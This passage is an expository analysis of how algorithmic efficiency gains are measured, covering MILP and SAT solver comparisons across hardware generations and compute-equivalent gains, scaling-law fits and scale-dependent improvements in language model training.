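Henry (2025) puts the size at which the new method becomes faster at 2^(1729¹²) bits per number, a bit count that itself has about 2 × 10³⁸ digits. The argument in the proof applies from this size up, and a careful programmer might make the method faster at smaller sizes, but the gain would be small. The speedup function is log log n divided by the handicap, where n is the number of bits, and log₂ log₂ n is about 5 for numbers of a billion bits and about 6 for numbers of 10¹⁸ bits. Even with no handicap, the new method would be only five or six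 times faster on the largest numbers that anyone multiplies, and a handicap of 6 would cancel that gain.

Lipton defends such algorithms because they can contain techniques that later become practical and can refute conjectures about what is impossible. That seems a fair reason to count them as progress in knowledge, but a survey that evaluates formulas at a billion items and leaves out their constants would also count them as progress in computing.

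### Old and new solvers on the same problems

Working programs for some problems have improved enormously even though the formulas predict no gain. One example is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a harder version of linear programming, the planning problem from the President's Council's report. In MILP, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send. A MILP solver first ignores the whole-number rule. If a quantity that must be whole comes out as 3.4, the solver splits the problem into one case where it is at most 3 and another where it is at least 4, and continues with each. The tree of cases can grow exponentially, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Under Sherry and Thompson's scoring, a faster method that is still exponential counts as zero improvement.

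Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured the gain by running commercial solvers from about 2001 and about 2020 on the same modern computer, with default settings and up to 24 hours per problem. Because different solvers do well on different problems, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one on each problem. They estimated the hardware gain separately, by running unchanged old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern computer.

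| | Linear programming | MILP |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that both generations solved | 56 of 60 | 105 of 339 |
| Average gain from algorithms | about 9× | about 50× |
| Gain from hardware | about 20× | about 20× |
| Combined | about 180× | about 1,000× |

The MILP figure comes to 22% a year from algorithms alone. For linear programming, Koch and colleagues report little theoretical progress in the period and attribute much of the gain to better preprocessing and to routines that exploit the many zeros in real problems. Neither result came from a change in the worst-case growth rate.

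The speedups varied widely around these averages. One MILP problem took the old and new solvers about the same time, while others took the old solvers as long as 6,000 seconds and the new ones a second or less. The averages also leave out every problem that the old solvers could not finish.

### What the time limit does to the number

The old solvers failed to solve 149 of the 240 problems in a standard 2017 collection within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on those 149.

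One common way to include such problems is to pretend that the old solver finished exactly at the time limit. Another is to add a penalty, by counting a failure as ten or a hundred times the limit. Koch and colleagues calculated the "speedup" on the 2017 collection under each rule:

| How a failure counts | 1-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| As the time limit | 37 | 335 |
| As 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
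| As 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

The measured gain for the same programs on the same problems ranges from 37 to 8,125. An old solver that failed after an hour would have needed more than an hour, so the first row's figure of 37 is too low for this set of problems, and 335 is a better estimate that is probably still too low. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same observation about an earlier series of linear-programming benchmarks, where a cap on search time made the early solvers look relatively stronger. The figures in the other rows are less meaningful because they mostly reflect arbitrary penalties. Koch and colleagues prefer to report the 50-fold gain on problems that both generations solved, along with the share of problems that only the new solvers could solve.

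*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the MILP speedup since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, including gains from faster hardware. The thousandfold gain that Koch and colleagues report is at the bottom of that range. The higher figures presumably depend on how one counts failed runs.

More time would not have helped the old solvers with many of the problems they failed to solve. Increasing the time per problem from two hours to 24 let them solve only 14 more. An exponential algorithm gains similarly little from a faster computer.

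### Which problems go into the test

The choice of problems can also raise or lower the measured gain. Koch and colleagues dropped problems that the old solvers finished in under ten seconds and the new ones in under a second, because their clock was too coarse to time them. Dropping more of the easy problems would have raised the average gain. They also dropped problems that the new solvers couldn't solve in six hours, including some from a 2003 collection that had resisted two decades of effort. Keeping these would have lowered the average. Developers have tuned the newer solvers on these same collections, which favours the newer solvers. However, people tend not to write models that the solvers of their day can't handle, so old collections contain few of the problems on which progress was greatest.

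Koch and colleagues summarise several earlier studies that found larger gains on harder problems. Between 1997 and 2002, one MILP solver became 12 times faster on average over 758 problems, and 528 times faster on those that took the old version more than 27 hours. For linear programming, the average speedup from 1997 to 2001 was 2.3 times, but it was more than 20 times for models with over 500,000 rows.

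The speedup rises with size, which looks like an exponent gain and probably is in part. But the MILP comparison is flawed because it selects problems for having been slow on the old solver, and solving times depend heavily on luck. Three leading solvers once had about the same average speed on a standard set, yet their times on single problems differed by up to a factor of 1,000. Even reordering a problem's constraints can change the time a great deal. A problem on which one solver was unlucky will usually run faster on any other solver, including one that is no better overall. The linear-programming figure is sounder evidence because the number of rows doesn't depend on which solver was slow.

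### Old programs on new machines, and the reverse

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tests whether it is better to run a 20-year-old program on a new computer or a new program on a 20-year-old computer. The programs solve SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things. Every known method for solving SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

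One team had three old solvers on a 2019 server, and the other had three recent solvers on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems, and the score was the number solved. This is in effect the fixed-budget measure, with the number of problems solved in place of the largest n.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
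|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one of the three old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| At least one of the three new solvers | 124 | 198 |

As a group, the old solvers on the new machine solved 124 problems, the same number as the new solvers on the old machine. Individually, the new solvers did a little better, averaging 94 problems against 80 for the old ones. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware.

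The gains from new hardware and new programs aren't additive, though. Old programs on the old machine solved 53 problems on average. The new machine alone added 27 and the new programs alone added 41, but together they added 138. The new programs therefore solved 111 more problems than the old ones on the new machine, compared with 41 more on the old machine, so the measured value of better algorithms rises with computing power. Some of this may be due to tuning. MapleSat, which won a 2019 competition, solved fewer problems on the old machine than siege, a much older program, did on the new one, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat's developers had fitted it closely to modern hardware. Some of it also comes from the test, since even the best new solvers had solved almost all the problems.

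Fichte and colleagues chose the problems with that risk in mind. A collection from the early 1990s was too easy to be useful, because Glucose solved almost all of its problems in under a second each. Many of the recent competition problems were too large to fit in the old computer's memory. They chose a set of medium difficulty, so that both teams could solve some of the problems. This makes the comparison between these teams fair, but it leaves out the largest problems, where newer programs might have the greatest advantage.

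They also ran a set of solvers that Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style, which helps separate the effect of the algorithms from that of the programming. On the 2019 computer, Knuth's version of the method that dominated in the early 1990s solved four of the 200 problems. His solver that looks ahead before each choice solved 20. His version of the method that replaced both in practice solved 98. Whenever this method reaches a dead end, it works out which choices caused the failure and adds a condition that permanently rules out that combination. All three methods take exponential time in the worst case.

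### How far the formula can be trusted

Formulas can also overstate a gain because they describe the worst case. The ellipsoid method for linear programming runs in polynomial time, which the older simplex method doesn't guarantee. By growth rate, switching from simplex to the ellipsoid method would be an immense improvement, like those that gave some families in the survey gains of more than 1,000% a year. But according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), no implementation of the ellipsoid method has ever performed satisfactorily, and researchers who went back to a version of simplex got astonishing results. Some inputs make simplex take exponential time, but they rarely come up in factory planning or airline scheduling. Formulas also overstate the gain when the exponents differ only slightly or when the new method moves much more data, as Strassen's does.

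The survey's score understates the gain when a problem takes exponential time in the worst case but researchers have learned to handle the cases that come up in practice. Work on MILP and SAT shows that a score of zero can accompany a 50-fold speedup and a large class of newly solvable problems.

The formula is about right when the exponent gap is wide, the problem is far larger than the crossover size, and ordinary inputs take roughly as long as the worst ones. Sorting easily meets the first two conditions. If merge sort's constant factor were 10 times insertion sort's, merge sort would still be faster on any list longer than about 60 items, and on a million items it would be 5,000 times faster instead of the 50,000 times the formula predicts. Many of the polynomial improvements in the survey have gaps like this, which fits Sherry and Thompson's finding that constants made little difference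 at a million items. Even then, the formula predicts how the speedup changes with n better than it predicts the speedup at any particular n.

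## How is an efficiency gain measured when the product is a trained model?

A trained model has no exact answer to match, so researchers compare a new method with an old one at a given level of performance. The compute-equivalent gain can depend on that level, just as the gain from a faster sorting algorithm can depend on n, the number of items sorted.

Some researchers measure the compute needed to reach a given loss. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses a scaled-down version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and a gain of 2 means reaching the same loss on a fixed body of web text with half the compute. Others measure the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1, a later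 model that reasons at length before it answers, on benchmarks of hard science and mathematics questions.

Researchers can measure the gain against an easy performance target or a hard one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, and notes that a fuller account would also cover capabilities and scale dependence. GPT-2's loss is an easy target by today's standards. If gains grow with scale, the 700-fold figure understates the gain at harder targets, much as a speedup measured on a short list can understate the speedup on a long one.

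### One number per improvement

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used procedure for measuring improvements in a common unit when different teams have tested them on different benchmarks. The procedure starts with a model trained by the plain method on some amount of compute, adds the improvement, and records the higher score. It then estimates how much compute the plain method would need to reach that score. The gain is this estimate divided by the original compute.

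The estimate is the difficult step, because the larger plain model often doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and could sometimes only set a lower bound. In one test, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model chose the best one. This beat a plain 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26-fold.

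Other estimates use interpolation. One way of training the model that picks the solution raised a maths score by 8 percentage points. Using 200 times as much pretraining compute raised the score on the same test by 20 points. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain would take 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much pretraining compute.

Both methods also need good tuning, because a new method looks better against a badly tuned one, just as Strassen's method looks better against a badly written standard program. Davidson and colleagues think they overestimated the gain from asking a model to reason step by step, because the large model in the comparison was trained on too little text for its size. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers needed 1.67 times as much compute with an older optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during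 training) as with the usual one. Other researchers have narrowed that gap with better settings.

### From a number to a function

Each of these gains was measured at a particular scale, and Davidson and colleagues avoid applying them to larger models. Gundlach and colleagues replace the single multiplier with a function f(C), where C is the compute the old method uses. The new method reaches the same performance with compute C / f(C). The usual multiplier is the value of f at one chosen C.

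A formula for f follows from the two scaling laws. Suppose both methods have the same floor L₀:

Old method: L = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

New method: L = L₀ + a′ × D^(−b′)

Here C and D are the compute each method uses. The losses are equal when a × C^(−b) = a′ × D^(−b′), and solving for D gives

D = (a′/a)^(1/b′) × C^(b/b′)

The gain is C divided by D:

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/b′) × C^(1 − b/b′)

If the exponents b and b′ are equal, the exponent of C is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. If b′ is larger, the gain grows with C.

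Setting f(C) = 1 gives the compute above which the new method is better, C = (a′/a)^(1/(b′ − b)). This has the same form as the crossover size for ordinary algorithms and is just as sensitive to a small exponent gap. Suppose the exponent is 0.05 for the old method and 0.06 for the new one, and the new method's coefficient is 10% larger. The crossover is then at about 14,000 units of compute, and the new method would do worse in any smaller test.

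The exponents look tiny only because the formula gives loss as a function of compute. If we solve for compute instead, the old method needs (a/ℓ)^(1/b) units to bring the loss within ℓ of the floor. With b = 0.05, compute grows as the 20th power of 1/ℓ, so halving ℓ takes about a million times as much. With b = 0.10, it grows as the 10th power, so halving ℓ takes 1,024 times as much. In the terms used for classical algorithms, the improvement lowers the exponent from 20 to 10.

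### One budget, two gains

In a made-up case with a = a′, b = 0.05 and b′ = 0.10, f(C) becomes the square root of C. If the old method has a budget of 10⁴ units, the gain is therefore 100. If the new method has that budget instead, the old method would need 10⁸ units to match it, so the gain is 10,000.

| Loss above the floor | Old method needs | New method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63a | 10⁴ | 10² | 100 |
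| 0.40a | 10⁸ | 10⁴ | 10,000 |

Both gains are correct because they apply to different models. The new method needs only 100 units to train a model as good as the one the old method trains with 10⁴. With 10⁴ units, the new method trains a better model, which the old method would need 10⁸ units to match. On a log-log plot, the gains are the horizontal distances between the two methods' lines at two different heights. Similarly, merge sort's speedup over insertion sort was far larger on the list that only merge sort could manage than on the one that insertion sort could also manage.

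The two gains are equal when the lines are parallel and close when the lines are nearly parallel. In this example, they would be 4.6 and 6.3 if b′ were 0.06, and 22 and 100 if b′ were 0.075.

The recipe from Davidson and colleagues defines the gain at the new method's budget, while f(C) defines it at the old method's. Davidson and colleagues note that the two definitions are equally valid but give different values when the gain changes with scale, so mixing them up produces errors. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the common term "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain. In the made-up case, a run of 10⁴ units with the new method has an effective compute of 10⁸. Multiplying by 100, the gain under the other definition, would give 10⁶, but the old method on 10⁶ units ends 0.50a above the floor instead of 0.40a.

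A real example shows a smaller gap. In *SNOO*, Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues (2025) tested an optimizer that runs a standard one for a number of steps, then pushes the model further in the direction it has been moving. Using the new method's budget, they calculated gains of 1.4 to 1.69 on models of 125 million to a billion parameters, with the largest gain on the largest model. They also reported that, on a model of 300 million parameters, the new optimizer reached the old one's final loss in 78% of the training steps, a gain of only 1.28. The definitions may account for part of the difference, and another part probably comes from reading the loss before the training schedule has finished.

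### How much the floor matters

The floor L₀ comes from the text itself, so it should be the same for every model tested on that text. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it by fitting the curve. Besides their own estimate of 1.9, Gundlach and colleagues list others from 1.68 to 2.01, mostly for similar web text. Two of those, 1.69 and 1.8, come from the same data.

Subtracting the wrong floor bends a line that should be straight on log-log axes and changes its slope. If the true floor is L₀ and a researcher subtracts F, the slope at loss L gives an exponent of

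b × (L − L₀) / (L − F)

An error in the assumed loss floor can distort the exponent much more for models close to the floor than for small models. Suppose the true floor is 1.9 and the researcher assumes 1.7. At a loss 2.5 above the true floor, about where Gundlach and colleagues compared small models, the exponent comes out 7% too low. At a loss 0.3 above the true floor, it comes out 40% too low.

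Much of this error cancels in the gain. At any given loss, the same factor applies to both methods, so it drops out of b/b′, the ratio that determines how fast the gain grows. Where researchers have trained models with both methods down to the same loss, they can read the gain directly from the two curves without using a floor. Gundlach and colleagues refitted their data with floors from 1.6 to 2.2 and found that the exponents changed little. Their extrapolated total gain also depended much less on the floor than on the difference between the exponents.

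One way to check a fitted loss floor is to compare whole training runs instead of only their final losses. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained families of models of increasing size on tasks such as predicting chess moves. They subtracted the fitted floor from each loss curve, then rescaled the curves so that every run ended at the same point. The curves for different sizes almost exactly coincided. When they subtracted a value far from the fitted floor, the curves no longer matched.

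### When the floors differ

The derivation of f(C) assumed that the two methods share a floor, but a fitted floor is only the level at which a method's curve flattens out, and that level can differ between methods. A model that can read only the last ten tokens will have a higher floor than one that reads whole pages, however much compute it gets. Kallusky and colleagues therefore fit a separate floor for each method.

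If the new method has the lower floor, the gain can grow even when the exponents are equal. Suppose both methods have b = 0.1 and a = 1, with a floor of 1.9 for the old method and 1.8 for the new one:

| Compute used by the new method | Gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 |
| 10⁴ | 18 |
| 10⁸ | about 21,000 |
| 10¹⁰ or more | undefined |

At 10¹⁰ units of compute, the new method reaches a loss of 1.9, which the old method approaches but never attains, so the ratio is undefined from that point on. Gundlach and colleagues list this as an edge case and say informally that the old method would need infinite compute.

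The rest of the table is more of a problem in practice, because a difference of 0.1 between floors looks just like an exponent gain, and published floor estimates vary by more than that. In their smaller experiment, Kallusky and colleagues fitted three constants per method to only four model sizes. They warn that such a fit may pick up noise, and describe the rise in the gain from 1.4 to 1.69 as preliminary. Their larger runs, which used up to 10²³ FLOP and benchmarks instead of web text, also showed gains that increased with scale, which is better evidence than the small fit alone.

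### From loss to capability

An efficiency gain measured on loss also holds for capabilities if models with equal loss have equal benchmark scores. That may be roughly true after a change such as a better optimizer, which helps the model learn the same thing from the same text. It is not true after changes that make a model better at particular tasks.

Even the loss comparison fails for some changes to pretraining. Loss is an average per token, so a new way of splitting text into tokens changes what loss measures. Gundlach and colleagues therefore used published estimates for tokenizers instead of running their own tests.

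On benchmarks, one improvement can have many different gains. Davidson and colleagues calculated gains for a Google model that had received extra training on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text:

| Benchmark | Gain from the extra training | Gain with majority voting added |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university science) | 67 | 2,400 |
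| GSM8k (school maths) | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science questions) | 5 | 12 |

Majority voting means that the model answers each question many times and submits the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues call some of these figures implausibly high and suspect the cause is the assumption that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. On a benchmark where extra compute barely raises the plain model's score, dividing by that small effect turns a moderate improvement into an enormous multiplier. If extra compute doesn't raise the score at all, the gain is undefined, as it is below the old method's floor. It is also undefined for tasks such as browsing the web, which a plain language model can't do at any size.

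Some gains also don't apply to the most capable models. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 10 for a model trained on detailed explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The technique makes it cheaper for a developer to match last year's model, but it doesn't help them exceed the best current one, which has no better model to learn from.

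Nobody has published a function like f(C) for the reinforcement learning that now follows pretraining. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls the question deeply uncertain and suggests that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning may lie in tasks unlike those in training, for which there is no agreed public measure.

### Moving the line or tilting it

A combined score avoids the quirks of single benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* merges results from 38 of them into one capability number for each model, on a scale where the GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. It relates that number to training compute F by

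capability = k × ln F + b

Here k is the slope and b is the intercept (not the exponent of the loss curve). If an improvement raises b by Δb and leaves k unchanged, the old method needs exp(Δb/k) times as much compute to match the new one at any scale. With the central estimates of k = 0.168 and an increase in b of 0.297 a year, efficiency improves by a factor of about 6 each year.

The increase in b is divided by k inside an exponential, so small errors in k greatly change the estimated gain. Estimates of k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models range from 0.12 to 0.20, which correspond to yearly gains of about 20-fold and 4-fold.

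An improvement can also raise k, which makes the line steeper. If the old and new lines cross at compute F₀ and the new slope is k′, the gain at old-method compute F is

(F/F₀)^(1 − k/k′)

This has the same form as the gain for loss curves with different exponents. For example, if the lines cross at 10²¹ FLOP and the new line is 25% steeper, the gain is 2.5 at 10²³ FLOP and 6.3 at 10²⁵. A researcher who had only models of about 10²⁵ FLOP could not tell this from a parallel shift worth 6.3 at every scale, though the two cases imply quite different gains for a model a hundred times smaller or larger.

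Comparing models at several fixed amounts of compute would distinguish a parallel shift, which adds the same capability at every amount, from a steeper line, which adds more at larger amounts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a rough version of this comparison, with yearly capability growth in 19 narrow bands of compute between about 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The results range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with no steady trend. Each band holds only three to ten models, and the paper concludes that the data are too thin to determine whether the gain depends on scale.

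## How much of the gain in language model training since 2012 depends on scale?

An often-cited estimate from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is that by 2023, better training methods had lowered loss as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have with 2014 methods. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. On small models, they could account for less than a factor of 100. They attribute most of the rest to two changes whose benefit grows with training compute.

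### Where the figure of 22,000 comes from

Ho and colleagues collected results for about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023, all scored on text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text. They fitted a scaling law in which loss falls as a model gets more parameters and training text. To represent better algorithms, they let the effect of each parameter and token grow exponentially over time at a constant rate. The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months.

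The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending that rate over the whole period, which Ho and colleagues call a naive extrapolation. They found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. The rate is also uncertain, with a preferred halving time of 8.4 months and a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400-fold, while 4.5 months gives about 17 million-fold and 14.3 months about 190-fold.

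Gundlach and colleagues date the 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues counted from 2014, the year of the earliest model whose training compute they knew. If the compute needed for a given performance had halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, the gain would be about 93,000-fold.

Ho and colleagues warn that their extrapolation does not account for scale dependence. Recent methods might do little for very small models, and an older design such as the LSTM can beat the transformer at small scale. The researchers say they have no compelling evidence that the full set of modern methods could be used to train an extremely small model that matches a much larger one.

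### What each change is worth on a small model

An ablation experiment removes one part of a system and measures how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured the compute needed to reach the same loss. They varied five things:

- the activation function, a simple nonlinear step that the network applies between its larger calculations
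- the positional encoding, which tells the model where each token sits in the text
- normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each stage of training
- the optimizer

Most of these changes gave less than a twofold gain. Moving the normalization step from after each block of calculation to before it gave a 1.87-fold gain, the largest among the changes to the transformer. A simpler normalization formula gave a 9% gain, and the three learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

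Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with a transformer, gives a combined gain of 21.7×. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern transformer with the LSTM directly, they measured a gain of only 7.9×. The product overstates the combined gain by a factor of 2.7, presumably because some of the changes solve the same problem. For example, a better optimizer and better normalization both make training more stable, so whichever is added second helps less.

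Gundlach and colleagues used published estimates for improvements that are hard to test on small models, such as better training data and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Even with these included, the total gain at small scale stays below a factor of 100.

### Training the old and new designs at several sizes

To test whether the gains grow with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models on web text: a modern transformer, an LSTM of the kind used before 2017, and what they call a Retro Transformer, which has the activation function, normalization, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule of an early transformer. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million, which is tiny by today's standards. Each family got the same amount of tuning.

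They subtracted the assumed floor of 1.9 from each loss and kept only the best result at each amount of compute. They then fitted a straight line on log-log axes to the points above 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The lines for the modern and early transformers are nearly parallel, so the four post-2017 changes together behave like a constant-factor gain. The same is true of the two optimizers compared. The LSTM's line is shallower. Moving the target from a loss 3.4 above the floor to one 2.5 above it takes about 27 times as much compute for the modern transformer and about 100 times as much for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows from a factor of 7.9 to 29. The LSTM's exponent is therefore a little under 0.07, compared with 0.093 for the modern transformer.

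Gundlach and colleagues then extended the lines to the amounts of compute that developers used. At 2017 levels, the transformer's advantage is a factor of about 77. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate for a notable 2023 model, the advantage is a factor of 352 for an early transformer that follows the 2020 scaling advice.

Ho and colleagues give a lower estimate for the same switch, 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. But their formula assumes that a transformer lowers the loss by the same proportion at every scale, so the gain it gives can grow only slightly, from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues compare their 77 with a figure of 60 that they credit to Ho and colleagues. That figure seems to be the 61 that Ho and colleagues quote from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which compared a 2017 transformer with a 2014 recurrent model on English–French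 translation. The 77 is close to that translation result but above the whole interval that Ho and colleagues estimated from their own data.

### A larger model or more text

The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide training compute between model size and training text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can therefore train a large model on less text or a small model on more.

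In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in about equal proportion, a recipe now called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Later researchers traced the 2020 mistake to testing models that were too small, leaving some parameters out of the count, and using the same length of warm-up at the start of training for every model.

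Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction without training any models. They took the loss formula from Hoffmann's team as the truth:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Kaplan's recipe, converted to the same units, is

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

With C = 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, this recipe trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens of text, and the loss ends 0.53 above the floor. The best split under the formula is 5.8 billion parameters and about 370 billion tokens, which lowers that to 0.43. With the best split, a developer could reach 0.53 using 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the gain is a factor of 3.7.

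The same calculation at other budgets gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from correcting the split |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

The gain from replacing Kaplan's recipe with Chinchilla's shrinks at first as compute increases, then grows. At small compute budgets, Kaplan's recipe makes the model too small for the amount of training text. The two recipes agree almost exactly near 10¹⁹ FLOP, and above that Kaplan's trains the model on too little text. The text term in the loss formula then falls only as C^−0.076, where C is training compute. This is about half as fast as the loss falls with the best split between model size and text, so the gain eventually grows with roughly the square root of compute.

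*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake had little effect until training runs became huge, and because finding it required a set of expensive runs. The table fits that explanation, since a developer with 10²¹ FLOP lost less than a factor of 2.

The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's recipe, but most used much more text per parameter than it recommends. At the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, the formulas give a gain of about 26, but they assume 0.08 tokens of text per parameter, and PaLM's developers used 1.44. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about 4 at that scale and 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which recipe the developers of many models used. The gain of 3.7 at 2023 levels is less affected, because there Kaplan's recipe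 calls for 0.86 tokens per parameter, which is closer to what developers used.

### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues multiply these gains to get the total improvement over the LSTM at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Because the gains multiply, the researchers credit each one in proportion to its logarithm, so a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10.

| Change | Gain | Share of the log gain |
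|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer with Kaplan's split | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | about 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The first two rows make up the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale-dependent changes.

That percentage includes the transformer's whole gain, even the part that already appears on small models. A stricter count would include only what scale adds. All the tested changes together give a gain of 7.9 times at small scale, or about 16 times with the factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assume for mixture-of-experts. The total gain at 2023 compute is 3,360 times, which is 210 times the small-scale figure of 16. On this count, about two thirds of the log gain depends on scale, and the other third appears even in very small models.

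The 3,360-fold gain accounts for 81% of the 22,000-fold gain on a log scale, but leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. If the true gain is the 93,000-fold that halving every eight months since 2012 would give, the unexplained factor is 28.

### Why the total fell by half

The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930 for the same period. The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, still gives that figure and attributes close to 90% of the log gain to scale-dependent changes. For 2025 levels of compute, the first version gave a total of 21,400 and a share of 91%. It used the same list of inventions for 2023 and 2025, and the total tripled because the model assumes that developers used about 18 times more compute in 2025.

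The drop from 6,930 to 3,360 comes entirely from the extrapolated gain from the LSTM to the early transformer at 2023 compute, which fell from 725 to 352. The other factors stayed at 3.7 and about 2.6. The transformer's measured advantage at the stricter loss target rose slightly, from 26 to 29. Since the extrapolated gain halved anyway, the two fitted lines must now diverge more slowly.

The most likely cause is a small extension of the experiments. The largest LSTM had 11.2 million parameters in the first version and has 20.5 million in the current one. Adding a few larger models at one end of the LSTM's line probably changed its slope slightly, which was enough to halve the total.

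### How far the lines extend

The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, if compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The fit starts at 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the LSTM's line is based on about one order of magnitude of compute, and Gundlach and colleagues extend it over five more. They compared the two designs at a loss of about 4.4, or a perplexity of about 80. The formula from Hoffmann's team predicts a loss of about 2.1, or a perplexity of about 8, for a well-trained model at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

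For a transformer with budget D and exponent b′, the gain over an LSTM with exponent b grows as D^(b′/b − 1). With b′ at 0.093, small differences in b have large effects by the time D reaches 2023 levels:

| LSTM exponent | Growth in the gain from 10¹⁶ to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| 0.065 | 430-fold |
| 0.070 | 100-fold |
| 0.075 | 29-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues tested how errors in the fitted lines would affect their total. The total ranges from 485 to 35,860 if they hold the lines in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million if they don't. Both ranges include the estimate of 22,000, but they also include almost every other proposed figure, so the agreement between the two studies is weak evidence for either.

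The scale-dependent share varies much less than the total gain. If the scale-independent changes still contribute a factor of 2.6, the share is 85% for a total of 485 and 91% for a total of 35,860. Even for a total of 17, it would be 67%. Scale-dependent changes therefore dominate even if the slopes differ only modestly, but the figure of 3,360 is accurate only if the slopes are almost exactly right.

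The two parts of the total also use different exponents for the transformer. The runs on web text gave an exponent of 0.093, and an outside replication found 0.092 to 0.106. The formula behind the factor of 3.7 uses an exponent of 0.154, which Hoffmann's team measured on other data with a different tokenizer. With an exponent of 0.093, the difference between the same two losses, 0.53 and 0.43 above the floor, would correspond to a factor of about 9.

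### Whether the LSTM got a fair test

The transformer's advantage depends as much on the LSTM's results as on its own. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain single-layer LSTM and left out later variants. They had some reason to use one layer, since earlier research had found single-layer LSTMs competitive at about 10 million parameters. In their own runs, one layer also beat two at both the smallest and the largest size, and improved faster with compute.

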